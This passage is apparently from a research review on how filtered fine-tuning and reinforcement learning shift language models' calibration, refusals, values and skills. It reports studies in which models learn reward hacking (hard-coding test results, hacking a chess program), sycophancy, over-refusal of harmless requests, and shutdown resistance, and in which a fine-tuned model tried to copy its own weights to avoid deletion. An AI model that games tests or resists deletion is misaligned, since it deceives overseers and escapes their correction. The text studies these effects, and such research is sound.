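SFT can also damage calibration, especially when it teaches unfamiliar facts. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on questions about 200 invented authors. Accuracy on those questions rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but the Brier score for stated confidence on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, worsened by 14.7 points (0.147 on the scale used above).

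Part of that rise reflects new errors. Accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions fell by 13.9 points, and if a model stayed 90% confident despite such a fall, its Brier score would rise by about 11 points. The model had lost some of its earlier knowledge, and its confidence had not fallen enough to match. Taking smaller training steps when the data were hardest to predict cut the rise to 9.1 points, with nearly the same accuracy on the new facts.

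This experiment used no filter, and its result may not apply to filtered answers that the model wrote itself. Prashant and colleagues prove that each training step can cause more forgetting the worse the model predicts the data, and a model usually predicts its own answers well. Filtered answers from a different model may pose a greater risk of forgetting.

Comparing models only before and after all their post-training can't show whether SFT or RL made calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models this way and found that ECE on general-knowledge questions rose by an average of 13 points after post-training. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The difference averaged 16 points with a "true or false"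 test similar to the one Xie and colleagues used, so self-evaluation results depend partly on how researchers frame the question.

Developers can repair some of this damage after training. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's raw scores for the answer options by a single constant, which makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the top choice. The constant is set by comparison with pretrained models, so the method needs no labelled answers. On medical exam questions, it cut Gemma 3 4B's ECE from 50.4 to 2.9 points. This kind of rescaling doesn't change the confidence a model states in its responses, or train it to decline questions.

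### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured how often four small open models abstained before and after RL. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. In ordinary training, all the questions had answers, so "I don't know" received the same zero reward as a wrong answer.

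All four models refused fewer unanswerable questions after RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable maths problems before RL and 8% afterwards, when the other three models refused 1% or fewer.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding refusals only on those reversed the loss in three of the models. The table shows the effect on unanswerable problems like those in training, unanswerable factual questions, and ordinary school maths.

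| Model | Refused maths problems | Refused factual questions | School maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model learned to refuse unanswerable problems only when they made up about 30% of its training data. The labels were also imperfect, as about 13% of the 300 altered problems that Shi and colleagues checked by hand did not meet their criteria. The experiment rewarded models only for recognising that a problem lacks a necessary fact, which is easier to reward than recognising that their own answer is probably wrong.

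The reward for abstaining on ordinary questions is hard to get right. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that penalising abstention led to more false answers and rewarding it led to too many refusals, so its method gives abstention a neutral reward.

None of these experiments included filtered fine-tuning. It would probably also reduce abstentions, because the usual filter removes them all. A better filter could accept "I don't know" on unanswerable questions, but only if the model sometimes says it. If the model abstains 1% of the time, eight samples per question will include an abstention for only about 8% of those questions. RL also starts with few abstentions to reward, but reinforcing them makes them more common in later samples. A developer using filtered fine-tuning may have to write the first abstentions by hand or run several rounds.

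### Testing filtered fine-tuning directly

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) ran most of the experiment needed to compare the two methods' calibration. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on counting problems with GRPO and with filtered fine-tuning, using the same prompts and verifier and three runs of each. GRPO was 8 to 11 points more accurate on test problems. Repeating the filtering for three rounds closed about 30% of the gap on one set of prompts. The study measured accuracy in several ways but did not measure calibration.

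One of its results may be a sign of overconfidence. After one round of filtered fine-tuning, the accuracy of the model's most likely response hardly changed, but the accuracy of randomly sampled responses rose from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. This would happen if the model became more certain of its existing answers without learning to solve more problems. But Chaudhry found that a reward for formatting alone raised sampled accuracy even further, so the improvement may have come from better formatting. The faster loss of token entropy under RAFT++ also suggests overconfidence, but a model can lose entropy and stay calibrated if its accuracy rises to match.

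The filter also left few examples of hard problems, which made up 34% of the mixed prompts but only 7% of the kept answers. Chaudhry kept every distinct correct answer, and easier problems produced more of them. As in the 70–30 example, a model trained on such data mostly sees problems it was already likely to get right.

A direct test would add four fine-tuned models to this design. The first would train on every correct answer, the second on one correct answer per question, and the third, as a control, on a random sample from the same pool. The fourth would train on both right and wrong answers, with the pass rate attached as stated confidence. The test would include some unanswerable questions and measure token probability, stated confidence and refusals separately.

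The researcher should also compare each fine-tuned model with a GRPO checkpoint of about the same accuracy. Otherwise GRPO could have a lower ECE just because it answers more questions correctly. Running the test with and without reasoning would show whether keeping one answer per question protects calibration, or whether reasoning makes the final answer look certain no matter how the developer selects the data.

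## Can filtering change a model's values when every kept answer passes?

Filtering can change a model's values even when every kept answer passes, because a filter checks answers one at a time while the model learns from the whole set. That set can contain more refusals or more agreement with users than the original pool. A filter also checks only some features of an answer, and training can pass on features it doesn't check. It is less clear how much value drift comes from the choice of answers itself. In the largest controlled study, selection by score explained few of the changes.

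### When higher scores go with more faults

Africa and Mani prove that picking the top-scoring answer can make a fault more or less common, depending on how the probability of the fault changes with the score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s has the fault, and suppose the developer keeps the highest-scoring of k answers. If η never falls as the score rises, the kept answer is at least as likely to have the fault as a random one, and increasing k never lowers that likelihood. If η never rises with the score, selection has the opposite effect.

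The proof uses the fact that the highest of k scores tends to exceed a single random score. The fault rate among kept answers is the average of η at the winning score, so if η rises with the score, keeping the highest-scoring answer raises the fault rate. This is the covariance rule for selection shift, applied to best-of-n.

Suppose the fault rate climbs steadily from 20% among the lowest-ranked answers to 40% among the highest, so that 30% of the pool has the fault. Keeping the best of three raises the rate to 35%, and keeping the best of eight raises it to 37.8%. No number of candidates can push it above 40%. When the fault rate varies little with rank, selection can change the data only a little.

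If a fault doesn't become steadily more or less common as scores rise, whether filtering increases or reduces it can depend on the number of candidates. Suppose the fault appears in 10% of answers in the lowest-scoring third, 40% in the middle third and 20% in the top third, which is 23.3% of the whole pool. Keeping the highest-scoring of two candidates raises the rate to 25.6%, but keeping the highest-scoring of eight lowers it to 20.8%.

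### Seven methods on 108 faulty models

To test this, Africa and Mani built 108 model organisms (models deliberately trained to show a known fault) from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used four faults:

- *Reward hacking* is gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task, for example by hard-coding the results that a test expects.
- *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that follows training on narrow harmful material, such as risky financial advice.
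- *Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user who is wrong. These models trained on maths problems in which the user's answer was always right, and then also confirmed wrong answers.
- *Spurious correlation* is reliance on a misleading cue, here the word "ambiance" as a sign of a positive restaurant review.

They then retrained the models with seven methods of *consistency training*, which trains a model to give responses that agree with one another. Five of the methods build training answers from the model's own output, but only two of these choose among several candidates. One keeps whichever of three samples has the highest probability under the model, and the other uses a separate ranking model. Of the other three, one discards prompts on which the model's answers disagree across formats, one has the model revise a draft, and one attaches the model's own grade to its answer. The last two of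 the seven methods train the model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains a misleading cue.

Africa and Mani also ran two simpler procedures on four of the models, with five runs each. *Greedy self-training* generates one answer per prompt by always choosing the most likely next token, then fine-tunes the model on those answers without scoring them. The other procedure is ordinary rejection sampling with an outside reward model from the Skywork family. The table shows the share of runs in which each fault became less common.

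| Fault | All seven methods | The five that build new answers | Greedy self-training | Outside reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 64% | 80% | 75% |
| Reward hacking | 63% | 53% | 70% | 65% |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 25% | 30% | 10% |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment and usually increased sycophancy. But the result for reward hacking depends heavily on the two methods that target misleading cues, which reduced it in 39 of 40 runs. The other five methods reduced it in only 53% of runs. Models trained with the two cue-targeting methods also averaged only 28% and 26% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%, while the other five methods left scores at about 52%. Some of the models may have stopped hacking because they had lost most of their abilities.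 The increase in sycophancy doesn't depend on these two methods.

The results also varied with the starting model. Averaged over the five answer-building methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 percentage points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points and didn't fall in any of the ten runs, but Africa and Mani treat these results as exploratory.

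Models that showed less of the fault under study weren't necessarily safer in general. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is safer. Scores rose in 489 of 494 runs.

### How much of this was selection?

Greedy self-training reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8, compared with averages of 9.1 and 1.8 for the five answer-building methods. Most of the reduction in reward hacking therefore occurred without any selection. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points under greedy self-training but rose by an average of 4.2 under the five methods. Africa and Mani infer that training a model on its own answers weakens some faults, while the scoring, selection and revision steps increase sycophancy.

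The test with the outside reward model is the closest to what developers do. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, which would be very unlikely if decreases were as common as increases (p = 0.0004). The reduction in emergent misalignment (p = 0.041) is not significant after correction for testing four faults. The results for reward hacking (p = 0.263) and spurious correlation (p = 0.503) could easily be due to chance.

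The sycophancy result is consistent but small, averaging an increase of 1.5 points. The significance test compares it with an even split, not with greedy self-training, which reduced sycophancy in only 6 of 20 runs. The difference between 2 and 6 runs could well be chance. Greedy self-training is also an imperfect control, because taking the most likely token at each step favours what the model already does most. Lambert's random-sample control would better isolate the reward model's effect.

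Africa and Mani conclude that selection by score was not the main cause of most of the changes. When they sorted answers by score, the fault rate usually varied by less than 10 points across the range. In one case, the rate ranged from 47% to 56%, so selection would have changed the fault rate in the data by less than nine points. Yet many trained models changed by more than such small differences could explain.

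They also varied the number of candidates for reward hacking on Llama 3.1 8B. With a single unselected answer per prompt, training cut hacking by 15% to 22%, depending on the method. Choosing among up to 16 answers did little or no better. With the separate ranking model, choosing between two answers raised hacking by 10%.

Who wrote the answers mattered more. When Africa and Mani replaced half of the training answers with ones from a small Llama model without the fault, the reduction in hacking grew from about 20% to 39%. With answers from a much stronger 70-billion-parameter model, the reduction shrank from 25% to 2%. They therefore attribute most of the changes to how the training answers as a whole differed from what the faulty model would normally write, but they don't claim a full causal explanation.

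### Same amount of data, different habits

Zeng and colleagues, whose selectors choose whole examples, also tested how each selection changed a model. They fine-tuned the same Llama 3.1 8B model on each selector's subset and on a random one. The subsets had the same number of tokens and the training settings were identical, so only the choice of examples differed. The table shows the results when each selector kept 10% of the pool. The "Loss" selector favours examples the model predicts poorly.

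| Selector | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Average length (tokens) | Sycophantic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 24.7% |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 28.5% |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 26.8% |
| Diversity of topic | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 | 25.4% |

The quality and loss selectors gave similar task scores, but the model trained on quality-selected examples refused 8.2 points more of the harmful requests. It also refused 1.5 times as many harmless requests as the model trained on random examples. A developer who looked only at the task scores would have little reason to prefer either selector.

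The selected data explain part of this. Answers that agreed with the user's premise were 1.31 times as common in the loss-selected data as in the pool, and 1.22 times as common in the quality-selected data. Both models became more sycophantic, the loss-selected one more so. Loss selection also made signs of refusal 1.25 times as common, but its model refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. The effect of refusals in the data depends on which requests they answer, so counting them isn't enough to predict what the model will refuse.

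Zeng and colleagues combine eight behaviours into one drift score, which measures how far a model has moved from the one trained on random examples. Drift was larger when the selector kept less of the pool. For quality selection, it was 0.52 when 1% was kept, 0.36 at 10% and 0.25 at 25%. A selector that keeps more of the pool has to accept more ordinary examples, which fit its preferences less closely.

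The size of the drift is hard to judge. The score divides each change by the normal variation between runs with random selection. If all eight behaviours have equal weight, a score of 0.52 means the combined change was only about half of that variation, which fits poorly with the paper's description of the drift as large. The results table gives the spread between runs only for the task score, and each selector had three runs, so the exact changes in refusal and sycophancy need replication.

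### Keeping the pool's mix of traits

The proposed remedy, *alignment-aware selection*, keeps the usual scores but adds a penalty when the selected set departs from the pool's mix of traits. It chooses a set S from the pool P to maximise

Σ s(x) + λ c(S) − ρ ‖μ(S) − μ(P)‖²

Here s(x) is an example's ordinary score, c(S) rewards broad coverage, and μ lists the share of answers with each trait, such as being long or being a refusal. The constants λ and ρ set how much coverage and balance matter. If 30% of the pool's answers and 50% of the selected answers are long, the squared gap for that trait is 0.04. Reducing the selected share to 40% cuts the squared gap to 0.01.

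The method adds one example at a time. Once the selected set contains too many long answers, further long answers score lower and short ones score higher. When ρ is zero, this is ordinary selection. When ρ is very large, the method mostly ignores quality and copies the pool's proportions.

Zeng and colleagues tested parts of the penalty on top of the quality selector, again keeping 10% of the pool.

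| What the selector balances | Task score | Drift in length | Overall drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6 | 12.3 | 0.36 |
| Topic | 71.5 | 10.8 | 0.29 |
| Style | 71.4 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| Refusals | 71.3 | 6.2 | 0.18 |
| All traits (full method) | 71.4 | 3.1 | 0.13 |

The full method removed nearly two thirds of the drift and lowered the task score by 0.2 points. Balancing topics alone removed only about a fifth of the drift, so most of it didn't come from selecting different subjects. The model's refusal rates also returned almost to those of the random-selection model, at 81.9% for harmful requests and 10.5% for harmless ones.

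The penalty protects only traits that the developer has labeled, and it preserves any faults in the pool's mix. It also balances each trait separately. Suppose a pool has 100 harmful requests, 80 of them refused, and 100 harmless requests, 10 of them refused. A selected set with 100 of each, but with 60 harmful and 30 harmless requests refused, would have the same overall refusal rate of 45%. It would incur no penalty, although a model trained on it would learn a worse policy.

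### Honest code with suspicious reasoning

A filter can also judge every final answer correctly and still miss a problem in the reasoning before it. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. In the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request), they told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution by writing code that returned the test's incorrect result for that one input. The model special-cased its solution 28% of the time.

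The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, and an LLM judge removed any remaining hacks. They also checked many by hand and discarded two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned the same model on those examples without the system prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before. When they kept the original prompt in the training data, hacking fell.

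The kept reasoning may explain the increase. It mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, included an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as wrong in 20%. In one example, the model considered adding special conditions to satisfy the incorrect tests, then wrote the correct function. With the system prompt removed, training taught the model to think about passing tests without being asked.

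Other researchers disagreed about how surprising this was. Some argued that the reasoning was an obvious cause, since a model that thinks more about hacking will probably hack more. One suggested that filtering had strengthened the effect by removing the problems where hacking came naturally and leaving talk of hacking on the rest. The experimenters replied that ten sampled solutions often included an honest one even for those problems, and that seven of ten randomly chosen examples contained nothing suspicious. Another critic suspected that the judge had missed some hacks, but the experimenters had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge to identify hacks.

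When other models were trained on the same examples, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had started with high rates, hacked less. Every model still hacked more than it did after training with the original prompt left in. Because the effect carried over to other models, it can't depend entirely on patterns that only copies of GPT-4o-mini would pick up. Training on the code alone, without the reasoning, would be a decisive test. The experimenters agreed that this would be valuable but hadn't done it.

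### Harmless hacks and harmful behaviour

A model may still give harmful advice after filtering has removed such advice from its training data. *School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, describes a dataset of 1,073 short dialogues about low-stakes tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. In each one, the user explains how they will grade the answer, and the assistant gives a poor answer designed to score well. For example, if the user plans to count polite phrases in an email, the assistant can fill it with them. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, and a judge based on the same model removed any with harmful or dishonest content.

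After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4.1 tried to hack a chess program in 94% of games. It also gave harmful answers unrelated to grading, such as encouraging a user to poison their husband and trying to copy its own weights to avoid deletion. Such answers were generally less common than in models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but attempts to copy the weights were sometimes more common.

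This result could have occurred even if the filter had removed every harmful dialogue, because the gaming was in the answers it was meant to keep. Training on the full range of tasks caused the broader misalignment, but training on the coding examples alone did not. Misalignment also appeared when Taylor and colleagues heavily diluted the hacks with ordinary dialogues.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that reward hacking learned through RL can also spread to wider misalignment. *Inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt openly permits or requests the hack, reduced the spread. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, removing such a prompt had the opposite effect. In both cases, what the model learned from an answer depended partly on the instructions that came with it, and a filter that grades only the answer would miss this.

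### Traits that survive content filters

A model can pick up some traits from training data that contains no visible sign of them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues sequences of random numbers. A filter discards any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. A "student" model, fine-tuned on the remaining sequences without the instruction, can become more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

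No filter for words or topics can remove this signal, because it lies in which numbers the teacher tends to choose. But the effect depends heavily on how the model is trained and prompted. Nief and colleagues studied it with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on whose *rank* limits how complex its changes can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 20.8% at rank 8. Without the system prompt used in training, the rank-32 figure was 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in larger OpenAI models, whose fine-tuning method is not public.

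In those experiments, the teacher wrote the data. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a biased filter can pass on a trait when a neutral model writes all the data. That model wrote five number sequences per prompt. A second copy of the model acted as judge and scored each sequence by how much more probable the sequence became when the judge's instructions said the judge loved a certain animal. SFT on the top-scoring sequences raised the student's preference for that animal by 0.9 to 2.0 points over a control. DPO, which also used the lowest-scoring sequences, raised it by 5.5 points for cats and 9.5 for lions but only 0.3 for pandas.

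This filter needed access to the judge's internal probabilities. When Magistrali and colleagues had the judge state its choice in text, as most LLM judges do, the instruction to love an animal no longer reliably moved the student in the expected direction. An ordinary judge is therefore unlikely to pass on an irrelevant preference through number sequences.

Ordinary text gives a filter more differences to select on. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with *logit-linear selection*, a method that Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced. The method starts from existing preference pairs and measures how strongly a model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, with and without an instruction to show some trait. It keeps the pairs for which the instruction raises that preference most. The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model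 to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, once for sycophancy and once for misalignment. Every student model tested showed more of the intended trait after DPO on the selected pairs than it did before training or after training on a random subset. Unlike the original form of subliminal learning, this also worked when different models scored the data and trained on it.

That is strong evidence that selection alone can change a model's values, since nobody wrote or edited any of the answers. But the filter was designed to produce the change and kept only 3.4% of the pairs, so the result doesn't show that a typical quality filter would do the same. The method also seems weaker for SFT. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an SFT version to build one small dataset for each of eight behaviours, but only four of the datasets passed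 their tests for a real effect.

Ye and colleagues also used three methods that write or rewrite answers. They collected 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each that made a model more likely to show an unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. In one of the three methods, a teacher model with a hidden trait answers ordinary prompts, and a keyword filter and an LLM judge remove every answer that hints at the trait. Many of the resulting datasets still changed the student model trained on them.

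Reading the data was a poor way to predict these effects. Machine-learning researchers examined 64 of the datasets, and in 63% of trials they named a behaviour that the data induced. Guessing would have succeeded in 50%. A leading language model succeeded in 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of those datasets induced. It was right 57% of the time about the specific behaviour that a dataset was built to produce. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again.

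## Does filtered fine-tuning shift values more than reinforcement learning?

Filtered fine-tuning can shift values more than reinforcement learning (RL), but the difference seems to depend mainly on where the training answers come from. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers, especially another model's, tends to change a model more than RL does. Filtered fine-tuning changed the model about as little as RL when researchers drew fresh answers from the model as it trained and kept only the correct ones. But most of this evidence is about lost skills, and none of the experiments below compared the political or moral stances of models trained each way from the same starting point.

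### How stances move at each stage

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through post-training. They took 550 questions from the PRISM conversations, covering 11 topics including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The model's stance is the average of these probabilities. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own in 92 of the 100 cases they checked.

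SFT changed stances early and substantially. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model became 38 points more neutral on immigration after SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. Most of that change came in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers from an older OpenAI model, hardly changed the Llama model's neutrality but raised its support for immigration by 15 points.

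The models were copying the stances in their data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples supported the topic. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of the neutrality the models learned was therefore probably GPT-3.5's habit of declining to answer. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

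Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two standard sets of preference pairs, using PPO, DPO or SimPO (a relative of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version). They describe the drift as minimal, but it varied. On one of the sets, support for action on climate change rose by 1 point under DPO, 20 under PPO and 27 under SimPO. Three of the nine changes in support, across three topics and three methods, were larger than the 15 points that Alpaca had added on immigration.

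These results don't show that filtered fine-tuning shifts values more than RL. The SFT answers came from other models, not from filtering the trained model's own output. SFT also came first, before the base models had learned to behave as assistants. Only PPO is RL in the sense of sampling answers from the current model, since DPO and SimPO train on fixed pairs of answers.

### Preference pairs that differ in stance

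The small drift in the preference stage depended heavily on the data. In the two standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took nearly the same stance and differed in style or length, so they provided little signal for favouring one stance over another.

To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had a larger Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supporting answer as preferred throughout one version of the data and the opposing answer as preferred throughout the other. The table shows how many percentage points the Llama model moved towards the preferred stance after SFT on WildChat.

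| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |

DPO could therefore reverse the stance a model held after SFT. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens stances a model already holds and moves it only partway towards others. That fits the immigration results but not the abortion results, where the model went from almost never opposing abortion to opposing it at least 90% of the time.

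PPO seems to preserve stances almost perfectly here. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to its KL penalty, and they found that a weaker penalty allowed more drift. But PPO and SimPO also used a learning rate of 0.0000005, which is one twentieth of DPO's and one fortieth of SFT's, so some of the apparent difference between the methods may only reflect the size of the training steps.

PPO also caused a large shift in another model's stances. When the opposing answers were preferred, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 54 points, compared with 31 for DPO. An RL method can change a model's values when the reward favours one side, but the size of the change depends on the model and the settings.

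### Fresh samples and failed answers

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether RL's fresh samples or its use of failed answers limits how far it changes a model. It measured this change as forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or a reinforcement learning method, GRPO with no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned the new task with GRPO, but fell substantially by the time it reached similar accuracy with SFT.

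Shenfeld and colleagues also filtered the SFT data for maths and science, sampling answers from DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o and keeping ones that matched the reference. Filtering for correctness therefore didn't prevent forgetting when another model wrote the answers.

They then compared four methods on the science questions.

| Source of answers | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
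|---|---|---|
| Current model, sampled throughout training | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Other models, fixed in advance | SFT: much forgetting | SimPO: much forgetting |

The most important result for filtering comes from *1–0 Reinforce*, which ignores wrong answers and is therefore filtered fine-tuning with fresh samples. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO and kept the model similarly close to its starting point. How fresh the answers are may therefore matter more than whether the method is called fine-tuning or RL.

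The comparison covers one task and one small model. The fixed answers also came from different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fresh sampling. Methods that use fresh samples can still differ. RAFT++ and GRPO both resample during training, but RAFT++ lost token entropy faster.

### Why a model's own answers can move it less

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own answers for correctness produces the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original, among all distributions that contain only correct answers.

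Suppose a model gives one correct answer, A, 30% of the time, another correct answer, B, 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Keeping only the correct answers gives a mix of 75% A and 25% B. The KL divergence of this mix from the model's original distribution is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92, as it is for any filter that keeps 40% of the answers. Data from a teacher that gave A and B equally often would have a divergence of 1.06, and data from a teacher that always gave B would have a divergence of 2.30. All three datasets contain only correct answers, but the model would have to change more to match either teacher than to match its own filtered answers.

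Shenfeld and colleagues prove that basic RL with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the fully correct model closest to the starting model, but only under idealised conditions that real networks don't meet. The severe narrowing that Park and colleagues observed under GRPO is one sign of this gap between theory and practice.

Shenfeld and colleagues built a much simpler task to test whether distance from the starting model explains forgetting. A small network had to label images of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. One SFT dataset labelled every even image 0 and every odd image 1, which was correct but far from the network's original mix of labels. Training on it made the network forget more about a second task, recognising clothing. The researchers then calculated the correct labels closest to the original mix. After SFT on those labels, the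 network forgot even less than it did after RL.

The KL divergence of the original model from the trained model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the simple digit task and 71% in the language models. It was the best predictor of forgetting, but the proofs concern minimising the divergence in the opposite direction, of the trained model from the original. In the digit task, that divergence predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93%.

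### Sampling once or every epoch

In *Retaining by Doing* (2026), Chen, Razin and colleagues help separate the effect of who wrote the answers from the effect of when they were sampled. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. One kind of SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and another used correct answers that the starting model had written before training. The table shows the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, for the two smallest models.

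| Model and new task | SFT on the larger model's answers | SFT on its own initial answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Using the model's own answers reduced forgetting in only three of the six cases and never brought it down to GRPO's level. This is surprising, because a model that matched its own filtered answers exactly would have moved as little as possible. But when learning to follow instructions, the Llama model moved about 20 times as far from its starting point as it did under GRPO. It had probably learned the particular texts in a fixed dataset, which it saw twice, instead of the overall mix of answers. A lower learning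 rate reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task.

At the start of each epoch (a full pass through the prompts), Chen and colleagues drew new answers from the two Qwen models and trained each model on its own correct ones. The models matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting. The data were only roughly on-policy, because the model changed during each epoch while its training answers stayed the same, so developers may not need to sample at every step to get most of the benefit. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also worked fairly well, with slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

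Other features of RL mattered less. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. Models trained with basic REINFORCE, which doesn't compare each answer with the group average, learned less than those trained with GRPO but usually forgot similarly little.

### Two humps on a line

RL forgets less than SFT, which may seem odd because SFT's forward KL is "mass covering", while RL's reverse KL is "mode seeking", meaning it favours a few peaks.

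Chen and colleagues explain this with bell curves. Their target distribution has two humps, one at −3 for existing skills and one at 3.5 for a new task. If the model is a single hump that starts near −3, it can only reach the new task by moving or stretching away from the old hump. By the time it has learned the new task, it has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old hump under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, so SFT forgets slightly less in this case.

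A real language model is better represented by two humps, because it already has many separate skills. Suppose the second hump starts at 0.5. Forward KL trains on examples of the new task and stretches the second hump towards them. It then takes probability from the old hump to cover the rest, which reduces the overlap by 0.12. Reverse KL trains on the model's own samples and slides the second hump to 3.5, leaving the old one almost intact. When the new task is much further away, reverse KL starts to damage the old hump too.

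A hump here represents a whole skill, whereas a mode in the earlier discussion of diversity was one of several answers to the same question. RL can therefore preserve a model's old skills while making its answers to each question more alike.

### Lost skills and changed values

Forgetting a skill is only a proxy for value drift, because either can happen without the other. For example, a model can keep its maths and coding scores while moving from neutral to supportive on immigration. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among their old tasks, and these relate more closely to values, but the drops above are averages that also include knowledge and maths tests.

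The KL result is uncertain evidence about values for the same reason. Even for skills, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. And a low divergence on maths prompts doesn't show whether training changed what the model writes about abortion.

Training a model on fresh samples of its own answers should preserve its values mainly when the reward is unrelated to those values. Suppose a model supports some policy in 30% of its answers, a teacher model supports it in 67%, and the filter doesn't select for stance. Filtering the model's own answers leaves support at 30%, while filtering the teacher's answers gives a dataset with 67% support. If the filter favours supporting answers, training on the model's own filtered answers also raises support, and RL with the same reward would tend to raise it too.

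Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, measured harmful behaviour directly. They instructed models to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, then fine-tuned each model on either its own lies or another model's, keeping the instruction in the training data. They applied an arbitrary rule to the answers, such as rejecting any containing a word that began with "a", so that even a model's own data differed from what it would normally write. They then asked unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, such as harmful advice. The table gives the rates when the test prompts included the training instruction.

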